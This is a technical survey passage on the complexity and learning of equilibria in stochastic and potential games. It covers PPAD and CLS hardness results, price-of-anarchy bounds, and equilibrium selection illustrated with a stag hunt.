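In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate their actions, and no player gains by committing in advance to a policy of its own. Such an equilibrium is much easier to find in a one-shot game, where it is a solution of a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, and each possible deviation gives one linear inequality. With two players and ten actions each, there are 100 unknowns and 20 of these inequalities.

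In a stochastic game, the same approach works backwards from a final stage, with continuation values added to each table. If we measure values as averages per stage, cutting the game off after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) stages introduces an error of at most ε (46 stages for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01). The resulting behaviour depends on the stage as well as the state. If the players must act the same way at every visit to a state, the unknown probabilities also determine the continuation values, so the inequalities are no longer linear.

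Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a constant discount factor and a constant permitted error. Here, no player may gain more than the permitted error by deviating, whatever the starting state. If this condition only has to hold on average over starting states, hardness for a constant error depends on an unproved conjecture called "PCP for PPAD". Every stationary Nash policy is also a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, so stationary Nash policies are at least as hard to find.

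Their games are turn-based, so only one player's action matters in each state. The players therefore have nothing to coordinate, and every coarse correlated equilibrium yields a Nash policy. This left open whether finding coarse correlated equilibria is hard only when they reduce to Nash policies in this way. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) prove that it is also hard in other games. The problem stays PPAD-complete when one player controls all the transitions, both players affect the payoffs and each has two actions. It becomes easy if the players may draw one shared random number at the start and use it to determine their policies for the whole game.

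Players can also learn a coarse correlated equilibrium that depends on the stage. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm for this that needs shared random numbers and a number of samples linear in the number of players. An earlier method, V-learning, returns policies that depend on the history of play, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out.

### Independent learners in general games

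In a one-shot game, learners can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium without coordinating. A player's regret is what the best single policy would have earned against the others' past play, minus what the player earned. If every player's average regret tends to zero, the distribution of their past joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Several fast learning rules bring average regret to zero in this way.

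*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves three hardness results for no-regret learning in stochastic games with a fixed number of stages. The first concerns policies under which players randomise independently and react only to the current state. If PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, then no polynomial-time algorithm can produce, for every two-player game, a sequence of such policies with vanishing average regret for both players. With three players, the result also covers policies with memory, on the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve PPAD problems in polynomial time either. If the players do not know the game, the number of episodes they need to achieve low regret grows exponentially with the number of players, whatever their computing power. All three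 results hold even if one program controls every player.

The proof supposes that the players have used T profiles of policies in a game where each stage repeats a one-shot game whose equilibria are hard to find. A deviating player who remembers the opponent's early moves can infer which of the T profiles is in use and reply to it for the rest of the episode. The number of stages needed to infer the profile grows only with the logarithm of T. If even this deviation gains almost nothing, the players must already be near an equilibrium of the one-shot game at some stage, so the sequence of profiles could be used to find one. The argument needs deviations with memory. Erez and co-authors had already shown that learners can achieve low regret against deviations that react only to the current state.

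The barrier does not apply to Markov potential games. Ding and colleagues bound the largest gain any player could get by changing policy alone, averaged over the rounds. A player's average regret is never larger than this average, because no single policy can do better over all rounds than a separate best reply in each. So when the mismatch coefficient is moderate, players who follow their own gradients produce the kind of low-regret sequences that Foster and colleagues rule out in general.

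### Exact equilibria are hard even with a potential

A potential makes approximate equilibria easy to find, but not exact ones. Fabrikant and co-authors proved in 2004 that finding an equilibrium without randomisation is PLS-complete in congestion games on road networks. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium, mixed or not, is CLS-complete in general congestion games, where a player's options can be any sets of resources, not only routes through a network.

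They start from a function φ whose flat points are hard to find and build a game around it. One group of players chooses a point x, another chooses a point y, and everyone receives

−‖x − y‖² + εφ(x)

for a small ε. Because matching the other group matters most, the players cannot spread their probabilities widely. But a group that moves a short distance h away from the other loses only h², while its gain from φ is proportional to h, so a small step uphill pays wherever φ has a slope. In equilibrium, the players must therefore be near a flat point. The rest of the proof replaces these choices of real numbers with many players who each choose from a few actions. Some of them act as the gates of a circuit that computes φ, with payoffs that shrink exponentially from one layer to the next.

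This construction needs payoffs that depend on five players at once. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, prove CLS-completeness for two much simpler classes of games. In one, players choose routes through a network, and the travel time on each road is proportional to the number of players using it. In the other, players with two actions each are linked in a network, and each pair of neighbours plays a game in which both receive the same payoff.

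The reduction starts from a hard problem, finding a flat point of a quadratic function. That function contains squares, but the potential of a network coordination game contains products of different players' probabilities and no squares. The reduction therefore replaces each square x² with a product xy of two copies and adds further players as switches. If any switch player randomises, the construction forces the copies to agree, and their common value leads to a solution. If none does, the switches describe a local optimum on a fine grid, which also leads to a solution.

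A congestion game repeated with discount factor γ is a Markov potential game with one state. Discounting multiplies every stationary policy's payoff, and the potential, by 1/(1 − γ), which leaves the equilibria unchanged. Finding a Nash equilibrium, possibly mixed, of a congestion game is CLS-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for exact Nash policies in all Markov potential games would solve every problem in CLS.

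The hardness depends on the input being a short description of the game. Fifty drivers with two routes each have about 10¹⁵ joint actions, but one page is enough to list the roads and their travel times. If the input is the full payoff table, one can find an equilibrium of a one-state potential game by scanning it. With several states, if the potential is the discounted sum of a known function φ(s, a), a planner can treat each joint action as a single action and solve a Markov decision process with payoffs φ. The optimal policy maximises the potential, so it is a Nash policy.

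### Why this does not contradict the gradient bounds

Projected gradient reaches an ε-Nash policy in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². An error of ε = 2⁻ᵇ takes b binary digits to write down, but 1/ε² is 4ᵇ, which is about 10¹² for 20 digits and 10²⁴ for 40. CLS-completeness is evidence against algorithms whose running time is polynomial in b, but it does not rule out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε. In the circuit construction, the difficulty comes from some players' exponentially small incentives, which a coarse ε ignores.

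Daskalakis and colleagues showed that an ε-equilibrium is hard to find in general stochastic games, even for a coarse ε. In a Markov potential game with a fixed discount factor γ, the gradient bound is polynomial in the numbers of players, actions and states if play is equally likely to start in each state. No player can then gain more than Sε by changing strategy, whichever of the S states play starts in.

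Learners cannot find very precise equilibria quickly, even with unlimited computing power. In *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2020), Babichenko and Rubinstein assume that each player knows only its own payoffs and count the bits that the players must exchange to find an equilibrium. With n players and two actions each, this count grows at least exponentially in √n, even if the game is a potential game and a tiny error is allowed. Players who learn from their own payoffs reveal little about them in each round, so they need many rounds to reach such an equilibrium.

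An ε-equilibrium, where no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, may also lie far from every exact equilibrium. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that even in three-player potential games, ε may have to be doubly exponentially small, of the order of 1/2^(2ⁿ), to guarantee that an exact equilibrium is nearby.

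### A stag hunt

Players may reach an equilibrium and still all be badly off. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag requires both hunters and is worth 4 to each, while a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 | Potential Φ | Dummy term of player 1 |
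|---|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| stag, hare | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| hare, stag | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| hare, hare | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter who leaves a joint stag hunt loses 1, and one who leaves a joint hare hunt loses 3, so the potential is 1 at the first equilibrium and 3 at the second. The potential is therefore highest at the equilibrium both hunters like less. This happens because each hunter's dummy term is 3 higher when the other hunts stag, and neither hunter takes the other's dummy term into account.

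Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players hunt stag. Each player prefers stag when the other's probability is above ¾. Small gradient steps lead to the stag equilibrium if p + q starts above 1.5 and to the hare equilibrium if it starts below. From a random starting point, they lead to the hare equilibrium seven times out of eight.

The loss can be larger. If a shared stag were worth 5.9 to each hunter, the potential would be 2.9 at joint stag and still 3 at joint hare, even though joint hare would give the players only about half as much.

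Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions to exclude unreasonable equilibria. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, for example, must survive small mistakes by the other players. Both equilibria of the stag hunt meet this definition, because each player strictly prefers its equilibrium action. In congestion games whose costs are polynomials of degree d, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues show that even perfect equilibria can be worse than the optimum by a factor that grows as d to a power proportional to d.

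### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total payoff in the worst equilibrium divided by the largest total the players could achieve. In the stag hunt it is 6/8, or 0.75. Leonardos and colleagues left open how to bound it for Markov potential games, and Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, gave a first answer. Let V(π) be the players' total value and π* the best profile. They require, for some constants α and β,

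Σ Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≥ αV(π*) − βV(π).

The left side adds up what each player would earn by switching alone to its part of the best profile. At a Nash policy, no player gains from such a switch, so the left side is at most V(π). Therefore V(π) is at least α/(1 + β) times V(π*). But the condition is hard to check because it concerns long-run values.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, need to check only single-stage payoffs, in games where each player's actions affect only its own state and its policy depends only on that state. If v is the total welfare at a stage, their condition is

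Σ [rᵢ(s, a) − rᵢ(sᵢ*, aᵢ*, s₋ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ (1 + μ)v(s, a) − λv(s*, a*)

for all pairs of states and actions, and the price of anarchy is then at least λ/(1 + μ). The proof draws one course of play from the equilibrium and another, independently, from the optimum. When player i switches to its part of the optimum, its own states follow the second course and everyone else's still follow the first, because no player can affect another's state. The inequality therefore applies at every stage, and adding up the stages gives the bound.

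One application is to robots that move around a grid and collect the value of the cells they cover. If each robot receives only the value that it alone covers, or if all receive the total, the price of anarchy is at least ½. A one-stage example attains this bound. Robot 1 can cover cell A or cell B, each worth 1, and robot 2 can cover A or a worthless cell C. If robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes C, neither gains by moving, and the total is 1. The total would be 2 if robot 1 took B and robot 2 took A.

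This equilibrium disappears under a rule that gives each robot a cell's full value if it covers the cell alone, 0.42 of the value if two robots cover it, and 0.25 if three do. Robot 2 then moves to A for 0.42, and robot 1 leaves for B. With the general version of this rule, the price of anarchy is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In a simulation with three robots on a 7-by-7 grid, learners collected about 50 of a possible 70.

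Good equilibria at every stage do not guarantee good equilibria in the whole game. In a counterexample of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, two players with identical payoffs each choose A or B once, and the choice fixes their states for two later stages. The first stage gives each player 2 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The second gives each player 0 if both chose A, 1 if only one did and 2 if neither did. Separately, the stages have prices of anarchy of ½ and 1. Over both stages, each player gets 2 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B and 1 otherwise, so in one mixed equilibrium each chooses A with probability ¾ and expects 7/4. This is 7/16 of the best payoff, which is below the price of anarchy of either stage. Because the second stage favours B, each player is indifferent only if the other chooses A more often than the first stage alone would require.

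### Which equilibrium the learners reach

The equilibrium a gradient rule reaches depends on where it starts, as in the stag hunt, and no theorem guarantees a good one. Chen and colleagues compared rules in games where two, three or five players with identical payoffs try to get into the same state. Over ten random starts, natural gradient ended with the highest total payoffs and ordinary softmax gradient with the lowest. Their guarantee applies to a version in which only the player with the most to gain updates its policy, so it covers neither of these rules.

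Learning rules with deliberate mistakes can select among equilibria. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player at a time revises its action, picking each action with probability proportional to ε^(−payoff), where ε is small. In a game with potential Φ, the long-run frequency of each joint action is then proportional to ε^(−Φ). For the stag hunt with ε = 0.1, the weights are 10 for joint stag, 1,000 for joint hare and 1 for each of the other two joint actions, so the players hunt hare together about 99 per cent of the time. A player who revises during a joint stag hunt switches to hare about 9 per cent of the time, which lowers its payoff by 1. During a joint hare hunt, switching to stag lowers its payoff by 3 and happens in only 0.1 per cent of revisions.

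In *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) extend such rules to stochastic games with a fixed number of stages. The players estimate the value of every joint action in every state and stage, and apply the one-shot rule to these values. In Markov potential games, log-linear learning then leads to policies that maximise the potential as ε tends to zero. The stag hunt shows that these policies need not be the best for the players.

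A rule by Jason Marden and co-authors maximises the total payoff instead. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each player is either content or discontent. A content player repeats its action and rarely experiments, while a discontent one picks at random. After any change in play, a player becomes content with probability ε^(1 − payoff). If we divide the stag hunt's payoffs by 4, both hunters are certain to become content after a joint stag hunt. After a joint hare hunt, each becomes content with probability ε^(1/4), which is about 0.32 at ε = 0.01, so both become content with probability 0.1. The outcome the rule selects need not be an equilibrium. The proof requires that no group of players be cut off from the others' influence.

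Zhang, Zardini and colleagues tested both rules on a two-stage stag hunt in which each player earns 3.75 if both hunt stag twice and 1 if both hunt hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning concentrated on hare and the other rule on stag. Unlike the gradient rules, both require every player to observe the others' actions and store a value for each joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. The guarantees hold only in the limit and don't bound the number of rounds needed.
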